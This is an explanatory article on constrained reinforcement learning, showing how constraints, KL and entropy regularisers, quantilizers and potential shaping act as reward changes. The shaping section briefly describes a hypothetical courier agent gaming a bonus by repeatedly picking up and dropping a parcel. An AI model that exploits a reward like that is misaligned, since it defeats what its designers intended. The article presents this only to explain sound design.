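# Constraints and regularisers in reinforcement learning as changes to the reward

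## How an agent's task is written as an optimisation problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. The people who train an agent usually care about other things as well. A delivery robot should be quick but should not break the parcels, and a language model trained to be helpful should not start producing gibberish. To address this, they can add a constraint, which limits some measured quantity such as average damage, or a regulariser, which penalises the behaviour itself, for example for how predictable it is or how far it has moved from an earlier version.

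Under fairly broad conditions, adding a constraint or a regulariser has the same effect as changing the reward. The argument starts from linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, so the first step is to write the agent's task in that form.

### Decision processes and the courier example

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states $s$, a finite set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A distribution $\mu(s)$ gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

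A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. The policy class is the set of policies that the agent may use or can represent. For instance, a small neural network can represent only some policies. For now, the class contains every policy.

Because the process never ends, the plain sum of rewards could be infinite. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 cures this by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum from each state:

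$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The return $J(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)V^\pi(s)$ averages the value $V^\pi(s)$ over starting states and multiplies the result by $1-\gamma$. This gives the reward at step $t$ a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. These weights sum to one, so the return is a weighted average of the expected rewards at each step. A robot that receives a reward of 10 at every step has a return of 10, whereas the unscaled sum at $\gamma=0.99$ would be 1,000.

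In a small example, a courier robot chooses at every step to drive fast, for a reward of 10 and damage of 1, or slow, for a reward of 6 and no damage. There is only one state, so a policy is a single number $p$, the probability of driving fast. The average reward is $10p+6(1-p)=6+4p$ and the average damage is $p$. With no limit on damage, the best policy is to always drive fast, which gives an average reward of 10. If average damage may not exceed 0.25, the best policy is to drive fast a quarter of the time, which gives an average reward of 7.

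That policy has to randomise, because the only deterministic policy within the limit is to drive slowly always, which earns 6. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example in which the best policy must also randomise. An agent on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or cross to the right. On the right it can only stay, and it earns 1 per step under both of the example's rewards. Crossing earns 1 under the main reward but −1 under the second, whose expected total must not fall below zero. Suppose only the first step counts ($\gamma=0$) and the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. When on the left, it must then stay there with probability at least 2/3. The best permitted policy earns 1/2, while the only permitted deterministic policy earns 1/4. The best policy also changes with the starting probability, whereas in an ordinary decision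 process, without the second reward, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

### Occupancy measures

The return is a sum over time steps, but one can regroup it by state and action. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The entries of $\rho^\pi$ are non-negative and sum to one. Many authors call this measure the "visitation density". If the process stopped after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ would be the probability that $(s,a)$ is the last pair before the stop. For the courier, the measure has two entries, $p$ for fast and $1-p$ for slow.

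Regrouping the sum gives

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Because the reward is fixed, the return is a weighted sum of the occupancy measure's entries, so it is linear in the occupancy measure, but it is not linear in the policy. Suppose an agent stands in a hall and can enter an office or leave. In the office it can press a button for a reward of 1 or ignore it, and then the episode ends. If the agent enters with probability $p$ and presses with probability $q$, its return is $\gamma pq$, a product of two unknowns. At $\gamma=0.9$, the policy "enter, press" has a return of 0.9 and the policy "leave, ignore" has a return of 0. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy with $p=q=1/2$ and a return of 0.225, whereas averaging their occupancy measures gives a return of 0.45, the midpoint of the two returns.

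To recover a policy from an occupancy measure, divide each entry by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

If the total is zero, the policy never visits the state, so any choice of action will do. In the averaged measure from the hall and the office, the agent enters the office on half its visits to the hall, and all the visits to the office come from the policy that presses the button. The recovered policy therefore enters half the time and always presses the button once inside, which does collect 0.45.

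Every policy, even one that consults its whole history before acting, has the same occupancy measure as the policy recovered from that measure, which looks only at the present state. Szepesvári proves this by showing that the shares of time the two policies spend in the various states satisfy the same linear equations, one per state. Because $\gamma<1$, these equations have exactly one solution, so the shares are equal. A search over occupancy measures is therefore a search over all policies, and it is easier to reason about. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) uses occupancy measures for constrained processes, whose optimisation problem is non-convex in the policy (a local search may stall at a point that is not the best) but convex in the occupancy measure.

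### The value problem and the occupancy problem

Two linear programs describe the same task. The value problem has one unknown $v(s)$ for each state:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_v\quad &(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\,v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a.\end{aligned}$$

The lower line requires $v(s)$ to be at least the expected reward for taking action $a$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v$ of the next state. These are the Bellman inequalities. The optimal value function $V^*$ satisfies them, with equality for the best action in each state. Any other $v$ that satisfies them is an upper bound on $V^*$, and *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance* (2025) builds its method on this fact. The bound holds because, under any policy, each reward is on average at most $v$ of the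 current state minus $\gamma$ times $v$ of the next one, and in the discounted sum everything cancels except $v$ of the starting state. The top line minimises this bound, and the minimum is $V^*$.

The occupancy problem has one unknown for each state-action pair:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\rho\quad &\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for all } s,\\ &\rho(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for all } s,a.\end{aligned}$$

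The top line is the return. The middle line requires the time spent in each state to equal the time that begins there plus the time that arrives from any state, including itself. The last line requires the shares to be non-negative. Summing the middle line over all states shows that the shares sum to one, so this needs no separate constraint. Every $\rho$ that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy recovered from it by division.

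Both problems have the same optimal value. Take any $v$ that satisfies the Bellman inequalities and any $\rho$ that satisfies the flow equations. Multiply each flow equation by $v(s)$, add them up, and subtract the return from both sides:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\Big[v(s)-r(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big].$$

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for processes with a fixed horizon. Every $\rho(s,a)$ and every bracket on the right-hand side is nonnegative, so the value problem's objective is always at least as large as the occupancy problem's. Suppose $v$ is $V^*$ and $\rho$ is the occupancy measure of a policy that always picks a best action. Then $\rho$ puts weight only on pairs whose bracket is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and the two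 objectives are equal.

For the courier without a damage limit, the Bellman inequalities reduce to $(1-\gamma)v\ge 10$ and $(1-\gamma)v\ge 6$. The smallest value of the objective they allow is 10, which the courier earns by always driving fast.

Few people solve these programs directly when the task is large. The value problem has an inequality for every state and action, and for a robot that steers by camera, as Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Duality*, point out, every possible camera input is a state. The programs are useful mainly for working out what a change to the task does. A limit $b$ on the average of some cost $c(s,a)$, such as damage, becomes one more linear row in the occupancy problem:

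$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b.$$

Counting rows also explains why an agent with limits may randomise. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than rows, not counting the rows that only forbid negative values. The occupancy problem has one row per state, and every visited state needs at least one non-zero entry. If the agent may start in any state, every state is visited, so this solution uses exactly one action per state and the policy is deterministic. Wolfe and Dantzig (1959), in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, proved a lemma of this kind for long-run average costs. Each limit adds a row and so allows one more action, as with the courier, which has one state and one limit and mixes two actions.

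### Multipliers, strong duality and complementary slackness

A multiplier is a non-negative price that replaces a limit. Suppose the task is to maximise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)\le b$. Drop the limit and maximise this expression, the Lagrangian, instead:

$$L(x,\lambda)=f(x)+\lambda\,\big(b-g(x)\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The extra term in $L$ subtracts $\lambda$ for every unit by which a choice of $x$ exceeds the limit and adds $\lambda$ for every unit left unused. For any $x$ within the limit, this term is zero or positive. The maximum of $L$ over all $x$ is therefore at least as high as the best value under the constraint, for any $\lambda \ge 0$.

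For the courier, the Lagrangian is $6+4p+\lambda(0.25-p)$. Its maximum over $p$ is 10 at $\lambda=0$, 8.5 at $\lambda=2$, 7 at $\lambda=4$ and 8 at $\lambda=8$. The lowest maximum over all $\lambda \ge 0$ is called the dual value. Here it is 7, which is also the value of the best policy within the damage limit. The duality gap is the difference between the best value under the constraint and the dual value. Strong duality means that this gap is zero.

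Every linear program with a finite optimum has strong duality. If the objective or constraints are curved, strong duality still holds when the problem is convex (a concave objective to maximise, under convex constraints), has a finite optimum, and is strictly feasible. Strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, means that at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The courier's problem meets this condition because driving slowly does no damage. Outside these cases, the optimal values of the original problem and its dual can differ, for instance when the policy class is too small.

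Strong duality brings complementary slackness with it. Let $x^*$ be the best choice under the constraint and $\lambda^*$ the price with the lowest maximum. Then

$$f(x^*)=\max_x L(x,\lambda^*)\ \ge\ f(x^*)+\lambda^*\big(b-g(x^*)\big)\ \ge\ f(x^*),$$

so the product $\lambda^*(b-g(x^*))$ is zero. Either the constraint is tight, meaning that the optimal policy meets it with nothing to spare, or its price is zero. The courier's limit is tight and its price is 4. Raise the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 and the best return rises from 7 to 7.04, which is 4 per unit of extra damage allowed. A limit of 1.5 would have a price of zero, because no policy does that much damage.

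The value problem and the occupancy problem are duals, so the variables of each are the multipliers on the constraints of the other. *A Note on Optimization Formulations of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) derives one from the other by attaching a multiplier to every Bellman inequality and then exchanging the order of the minimum and the maximum. These multipliers are the entries of the occupancy measure. Likewise, $v(s)$ is the multiplier on the flow equation of state $s$, and it measures how much an extra unit of visits arriving there would add to the return. It may be negative, unlike the multiplier on a limit, because it belongs to an equation. Complementary slackness between the two programs is the condition from the identity above, that an optimal policy takes only actions whose Bellman inequality holds with equality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes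 that an added limit, such as the one on damage, has its own multiplier. The reward offset, which is the amount that a constraint or regulariser adds to the reward of a state-action pair, is calculated from that multiplier.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Regularisers act on the action probabilities themselves. The entropy of a policy in state $s$ measures how unpredictable its choice is:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

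Entropy is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a courier that drives fast a quarter of the time has an entropy of about 0.56, and one that drives fast half the time has 0.69. Designers add an entropy term to the objective to keep an agent exploring.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

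$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the policies, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. From the courier that drives fast a quarter of the time to the one that tosses a coin, it is about 0.13, and in the opposite direction it is about 0.14. It is infinite if the policy ever takes an action that has zero probability under the reference policy, so a courier with "always slow" as its reference could never drive fast at any finite penalty. If the reference policy gives every action equal probability, the KL divergence equals the largest possible entropy minus the policy's own entropy. An entropy bonus is therefore the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference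 policy, up to a constant.

In the objective, each state's term counts in proportion to the time spent there:

$$J(\pi)-\alpha\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad \rho^\pi(s)=\sum_a\rho^\pi(s,a).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the temperature. When it is zero, the agent maximises only reward, and as it grows, the best policy moves towards the reference.

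### Names and history

Textbooks call the two problems in such a pair the primal and the dual, but authors in this field disagree about which is which. De Cooman and Suykens call the value problem the primal. So does *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (2020), which warns that Martin Puterman's standard textbook reverses the names. Eitan Altman's book on constrained processes takes the occupancy problem as the primal, as the section titles listed by its publisher, Routledge, show. Readers can reliably tell the two problems apart by their unknowns, which are state values in the value problem and shares of time in the occupancy problem.

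The linear programs are almost as old as the decision processes. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, used the joint probabilities of a state and a decision as unknowns, which amount to an occupancy measure, though he didn't call them that. He offered the method as an alternative to Bellman's equations. In November of that year, Wolfe and Dantzig credited the formulation to Manne, d'Epenoux and Oliver. D'Epenoux's *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* treats the case with discounting. The early applications were to stock control, where a firm decides how much to order given its current stock. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, showed which occupancy measures are achievable, reduced the constrained problem to a linear program, and derived its dual with multipliers. De Cooman and Suykens (2024, revised 2025) state the link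 between constraints and rewards in general form. They add limits on average costs, state visits, action probabilities or transitions to the occupancy problem, and each time the resulting value problem is that of an agent with a modified reward.

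## How a constraint on behaviour becomes a change in the reward

A limit on average cost adds one constraint to the occupancy problem. Because that problem is a linear program, the constraint has a multiplier. In the value problem, the multiplier times the cost is subtracted from the reward.

### The derivation for a cost limit

Start with the occupancy problem and the extra row $\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)c(s,a)\le b$. Attach a multiplier $v(s)$ to the flow equation of each state and a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ to the limit. The Lagrangian is

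$$\begin{aligned}L=\ &\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)+\lambda\Big[b-\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\Big]\\ &+\sum_s v(s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\rho(s',a')-\sum_a\rho(s,a)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

Now collect everything that multiplies the same entry $\rho(s,a)$:

$$L=(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)+\lambda b+\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')-v(s)\Big].$$

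The next step is to maximise $L$ over all non-negative $\rho$, with no other restriction. If the bracket of some pair is positive, $L$ grows without limit as that entry grows. If no bracket is positive, the best choice makes the last sum zero. So the maximum is finite only when every bracket is zero or negative, and it then equals the first two terms. Choosing the multipliers that make this maximum as low as possible gives

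$$\begin{aligned}\min_{v,\ \lambda\ge 0}\quad &(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\,v(s)+\lambda b\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a.\end{aligned}$$

These are the Bellman inequalities of an agent whose reward is $r-\lambda c$. The limit becomes a reward offset of $-\lambda c(s,a)$ and adds the constant $\lambda b$ to the objective. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier and the offsets add up.

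De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, write the limit the other way round, as a minimum $V_k$ on the discounted total of a second reward $r_k$. Their modified reward is $r+\sum_k w_k r_k$ with multipliers $w_k\ge 0$, and they subtract $\sum_k w_k(1-\gamma)V_k$ from the objective. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into an average. Their derivation includes this factor but their overview table leaves it out, which makes the subtracted term 100 times larger at $\gamma=0.99$.

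For the courier, the inequalities become $(1-\gamma)v\ge 10-\lambda$ for driving fast and $(1-\gamma)v\ge 6$ for driving slowly. The objective is $\max(10-\lambda,\,6)+0.25\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda=4$, the value found earlier. Both actions are then worth 6, and the objective is $6+4\times 0.25=7$, the courier's best return within the limit.

The courier's return is 7 under the original reward but 6 under the modified one. The difference is the constant $\lambda b$, the penalty for the damage that the limit permits. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but anyone who reads the modified return as real performance will underestimate it by that amount. De Cooman and Suykens prove that the best constrained policy takes only actions that are best under the modified reward. The converse fails for the courier, because every mixture of fast and slow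 has a modified return of 6. A later section deals with such ties.

### Tight, slack and impossible constraints

If the optimal policy satisfies a constraint with room to spare, that constraint's Lagrange multiplier is zero by complementary slackness. Its offset is then also zero, so only tight constraints alter the reward. De Cooman and Suykens prove this for each of their constraint types. A designer could remove a slack constraint without changing the best achievable return, but they note that it may still help guide the policy towards the desired behaviour while the agent is learning.

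A tight constraint can also have a Lagrange multiplier of zero. With a damage limit of 1, a courier that always drives fast meets the limit exactly, yet the objective is 10 at every multiplier from 0 to 4. With a limit of zero, which bans fast driving, no policy can keep damage below the limit, so the problem is not strictly feasible. Strong duality still holds because the problem is a linear program, but every multiplier of 4 or more is optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

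If no policy can satisfy the constraint, no multiplier $\lambda$ is optimal. Suppose even slow driving causes damage of 0.1 per step and the limit is 0.05. The objective is the larger of $10-\lambda$ and $6-0.1\lambda$, plus $0.05\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ is above about 4.4, this equals $6-0.05\lambda$, which is 1 at $\lambda=100$ and −44 at $\lambda=1000$. Every policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.05, so raising $\lambda$ always lowers the objective. The occupancy problem therefore has no solution, the value problem has no minimum, and the offset goes to infinity.

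When the multipliers are finite, a designer can use them to see how much reward each requirement gives up. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) reports an experiment in which an agent navigates among several obstacles, each with its own multiplier and a required safety level of 0.999. When one obstacle at a time was removed and the agent retrained, removing the red obstacle, which had the smallest multiplier (1.128), improved the average reward least, and removing the green one improved it most.

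A Lagrange multiplier measures the rate of gain from relaxing a limit slightly, whereas removing the limit relaxes it completely. In a linear program, each further equal relaxation adds no more than the last, so the multiplier times the size of the relaxation is an upper bound on the gain. The courier's gain equals this bound, since removing the limit raises its damage by 0.75 and its return by $4\times 0.75=3$.

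### The four types of constraint

The same derivation applies when $c$ is not a cost. Any constraint of the form $\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)g(s,a)\le h$ with multiplier $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda g(s,a)$ from the reward and adds $\lambda h$ to the objective. A constraint that sets a minimum instead adds $\lambda g(s,a)$ to the reward and subtracts $\lambda h$ from the objective. Each of the four types of constraint in De Cooman and Suykens is a choice of $g$ and $h$. In the table, $m_L$, $m_U$ and $m_c$ are non-negative multipliers, with one for each state-action pair, and $\rho(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$.

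| Constraint on | Row in the occupancy problem | Modified reward | Change to the value problem's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated cost | $\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)c(s,a)\le b$ | $r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)$ | $+\lambda b$ |
| Visits | $\rho_L(s,a)\le\rho(s,a)\le\rho_U(s,a)$ | $r(s,a)+m_L(s,a)-m_U(s,a)$ | $-\sum_{s,a} m_L\rho_L+\sum_{s,a} m_U\rho_U$ |
| Action probabilities | $\pi_L(a\mid s)\rho(s)\le\rho(s,a)\le\pi_U(a\mid s)\rho(s)$ | $r(s,a)+m_L(s,a)-m_U(s,a)-\sum_{a'}m_L(s,a')\pi_L(a'\mid s)+\sum_{a'}m_U(s,a')\pi_U(a'\mid s)$ | none |
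| Transition costs | $\rho(s,a)\,\bar c(s,a)\le 0$ | $r(s,a)-m_c(s,a)\,c(s,a,s')$ | none |

**Visits.** A maximum on visits to a state-action pair lowers its reward, and a minimum raises it. A robot that must spend at least 5% of its time at a charging dock receives a bonus there, just large enough to make the visits worthwhile. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) bounds visits to states rather than to state-action pairs, so the reward becomes $r(s,a)+\sigma_-(s)-\sigma_+(s)$, where $\sigma_-$ is the multiplier for the minimum and $\sigma_+$ is the multiplier for the maximum. One example in the paper routes electric vehicles through Manhattan and caps the density of vehicles at each charging station. There, $\sigma_+$ works like a congestion charge that is positive only at stations that have reached their cap. The paper defines density as a discounted sum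 that does not add up to one, so at $\gamma=0.99$ a cap of 0.1 on the share of time corresponds to a density cap of 10.

Qin and colleagues describe cost limits as a special case of density constraints. This is true if a density constraint can bound a weighted sum over states, but separate bounds on each state cannot express a limit on a total. Conversely, a bound on visits to a state is a cost limit where the cost is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Qin and colleagues object that this requires a separate cost function for every state, which is unworkable when there are infinitely many. The two formulations are mathematically the same but differ in how many multipliers an algorithm has to represent.

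Bounds that can each be met alone may be impossible to meet together. Suppose the courier must drive fast at least half the time and also keep average damage to 0.25. With a bonus $m$ for fast driving and a penalty $\lambda$ on damage, fast driving is worth $10-\lambda+m$. If $\lambda=m+4$, both actions are worth 6 for any $m$, while the objective is $7-0.25m$ and falls without limit as $m$ grows. The bonus and penalty both go to infinity, but the net change to the reward for fast driving stays at −4, so an engineer who watched only the modified reward would miss the conflict.

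**Action probabilities.** A bound on action probabilities limits how likely the agent is to take an action once it is in a state, however often it visits that state. The courier can meet a bound on visits, such as a cap on the time it spends speeding past a school, by slowing down there or by taking another street. If the cap is instead on its probability of speeding when it passes the school, taking another street doesn't help.

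The bound $\pi(a\mid s)\le\pi_U(a\mid s)$ is not linear in the occupancy measure, because recovering the policy requires dividing by $\rho(s)$. Multiplying both sides by $\rho(s)$ makes the bound linear and gives the row in the table. The right-hand side then depends on the occupancy measure and has no constant term, so the objective does not change. Instead, the right-hand side enters the reward as a bonus for every action in the state.

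For the courier, the damage limit is the same as a cap of 0.25 on the probability of driving fast. The multiplier is again 4, so the refund is $4\times 0.25=1$. Driving fast is worth $10-4+1=7$ and driving slowly $6+1=7$. The courier now earns 7 under the modified reward, the same as its real return.

The two figures agree because, at the optimum, the penalties and refunds in each visited state always cancel on average. They cancel because a multiplier is positive only where the policy is exactly at its bound. The value function for the modified reward is therefore the constrained policy's true value function in the states it visits. Each bound also concerns a single state, so one policy can be best from every starting state. A limit on a total does not allow this, as Szepesvári's two-state example showed.

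**Transition costs.** Control engineers often want to avoid abrupt changes, such as hard braking. De Cooman and Suykens give each transition a cost $c(s,a,s')$ and write $\bar c(s,a)$ for its average over next states. The constraint $\rho(s,a)\bar c(s,a)\le 0$ means that the agent may use a state-action pair only if its average transition cost is zero or less. Any threshold is subtracted within the cost, so to limit changes of speed to 5 km/h, $c$ is the change minus 5.

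The constraint therefore bans every pair with a positive average cost. The multiplier on a banned pair can take any value large enough to make the pair unattractive. The rule about tight constraints also covers pairs that the agent never uses, because their rows reduce to $0\le 0$, which is technically tight. De Cooman and Suykens therefore list both unvisited pairs and pairs with an average cost of exactly zero as places where the reward may change.

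A test on the average cost can allow transitions that break the limit. An action that changes the speed by 0 half the time and by 10 km/h the other half has an average cost of zero and passes the test, although half its transitions break the limit. A stricter version in the paper's appendix applies the row to each possible next state separately, which bans any action that could cause an abrupt change. The appendix also covers costs that depend on two consecutive actions. The rows for these costs contain the probability of the next action, so they are linear only for a fixed policy, and the method has to alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it.

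De Cooman and Suykens illustrate the difference between a bound on visits and a transition cost using a small grid where an agent walks beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100. They capped visits to two unstable squares and added a transition cost to sideways moves across two ridges. The trained agent went around both. The penalty on the unstable squares also lowered the value of moves towards them from neighbouring squares. On the ridges, only the sideways moves lost value, and the agent could still move up and down freely.

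### Ratio bounds and quantilizers

One use of a bound on action probabilities is to keep an agent near behaviour that people already trust. Let $\beta(a)$ be a base distribution over actions, for instance how often human operators choose each one, and forbid the agent to make any action more than $k$ times as likely as the base does: $\pi(a)\le k\beta(a)$. For a single decision, with the refund kept apart from the reward, the value problem is

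$$\min_{x,\ m\ge 0}\ x+k\sum_a\beta(a)\,m(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\ \ge\ r(a)-m(a)\ \text{ for all } a.$$

The smallest multiplier that satisfies each inequality is $m(a)=\max(r(a)-x,\,0)$. The reward minus its multiplier is then $\min(r(a),x)$, so the bound caps the reward at $x$. To find the cap, minimise

$$x+k\sum_a\beta(a)\max(r(a)-x,\,0).$$

Raising $x$ by one unit adds 1 to the objective and subtracts $k$ times the total base probability of the actions above the cap. These changes cancel when those actions have total base probability $1/k$. The optimal policy gives each action above the cap $k$ times its base probability, gives actions below the cap zero probability, and puts any remaining probability on actions exactly at the cap.

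With four actions worth 1, 2, 3 and 10, a uniform base and $k=2$, no action may have a probability above 1/2. The best policy therefore takes the actions worth 3 and 10 with probability 1/2 each and earns 6.5 on average. Capping the rewards at 3 gives the same value, $3+2\times\tfrac14\times 7=6.5$. The capped rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and adding the refund of 3.5 to each gives 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 6.5. Any cap between 2 and 3 gives the same optimum because the top two actions make up exactly half of the base. With $k=3$ the cap has to be 3, and the best policy takes the best action with probability 3/4 and the next best with probability 1/4, earning 8.25 on average.

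This policy is a quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction $q$ of a base distribution, here with $q=1/k$. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that expands on Taylor's paper, suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. In the example, this would mean sampling from the base distribution and keeping only actions worth 3 or more.

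The cap makes the policy cautious. If a faulty sensor reported the best action as worth 1,000 instead of 10, the policy would not change, because everything above 3 counts as 3. The ratio bound also limits harms that nobody measured, because for any non-negative cost $h(a)$, the expected cost $\sum_a\pi(a)h(a)$ is at most $k$ times the expected cost under the base. A ratio bound is stricter than a limit on the KL divergence from the base, which restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio and can let a rare action become far more likely.

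In a sequence of decisions, a bound on the ratio in each state caps the action's whole value (its reward plus the discounted value of what follows), and the ratios multiply across steps. An agent that may double the probability of an action at every step can make a particular sequence of ten actions $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely. The guarantee about unmeasured costs weakens in the same way, so a designer who wants it to hold for whole sequences needs to bound the ratio for whole sequences.

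### Potential-based shaping

The damage limit gave the courier's actions a modified reward of 6 each, and the equivalent bound on fast driving gave them 7 each. Both are correct, because some changes to the reward leave every comparison between policies as it was. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward of each transition. To see what this does to the return of a policy, average $F$ over its occupancy measure and group the terms by state:

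$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\Big[\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\Big]=\sum_s\Phi(s)\Big[\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\rho(s',a')-\rho(s)\Big].$$

By the flow equation, the bracket on the right equals $-(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. The return of every policy, deterministic or random, therefore changes by the same amount, $-(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\Phi(s)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. The ranking of policies stays the same. In the value problem, $v$ becomes $v-\Phi$ and the inequalities still hold.

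The courier has one state, so its potential is a single number and $F=-(1-\gamma)\Phi$ for both actions. At $\gamma=0.99$, a potential of −100 adds 1 to each action, raising both from 6 to 7. Any potential would work, so infinitely many sets of offsets enforce the same constraint. Anyone comparing the offsets from two training runs should first remove any difference of this form.

Designers mostly use shaping to speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, but a badly chosen reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose a courier gets a bonus of 5 whenever it picks up a parcel. It can then earn reward by repeatedly picking up and putting down the same parcel. If the shaping reward is instead based on a potential of 5 when the courier is carrying a parcel and 0 otherwise, picking one up adds $5\gamma$ and putting it down a step later subtracts 5. Discounted to the moment of picking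 up, that loss is $5\gamma$, so the two cancel exactly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential. They also proved a converse, that any change other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying the reward by a positive number can make the agent's policy suboptimal, unless one assumes something more about the process. In a particular process, other changes may well be harmless. For example, if the best action leads by a wide margin, a small bonus for another action does not change which action is best. *Reward Shaping*, a set of notes on the subject, credits related results to Porteus (1975) and points out that Ng, Harada and Russell derived their converse under an assumption about the transition dynamics. It also cites Devlin and Kudenko (2012) for an extension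 to potentials that change over time.

Offsets from constraints are usually not potential-based, because a potential-based offset would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, and these offsets are meant to change it. The damage penalty, for example, subtracts 4 from fast driving and nothing from slow driving, which lowers the value of fast driving relative to slow driving.

### Limits on the chance of exceeding a cost

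Everything so far assumes that requirements are linear in the occupancy measure, but many safety requirements are not. For example, a firm may require that the courier's total daily damage exceed 2 on at most 5% of days. Average damage doesn't determine whether the courier meets this requirement.

Two couriers work days of four steps. The first tosses a weighted coin at every step and drives fast with probability 1/4. The second tosses the coin once in the morning and drives fast all day with probability 1/4. Their occupancy measures are identical, with a quarter of the time spent driving fast, so every function of this measure, linear or otherwise, has the same value for both. But the first courier's damage exceeds 2 on about 5% of days (13 in 256), and the second's on 25% of days.

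*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the missing information to the state by replacing each state $s$ with a pair $(s,c)$, where $c$ is the cost accumulated so far. Because costs are non-negative, the total can cross the budget $c_{\max}$ at most once per episode. The probability of exceeding the budget therefore equals the expected number of crossings, which is a weighted sum of the expected visits to each state-action pair in the larger process. This makes the constraint linear again, and its multiplier becomes a penalty in the reward for crossing the budget.

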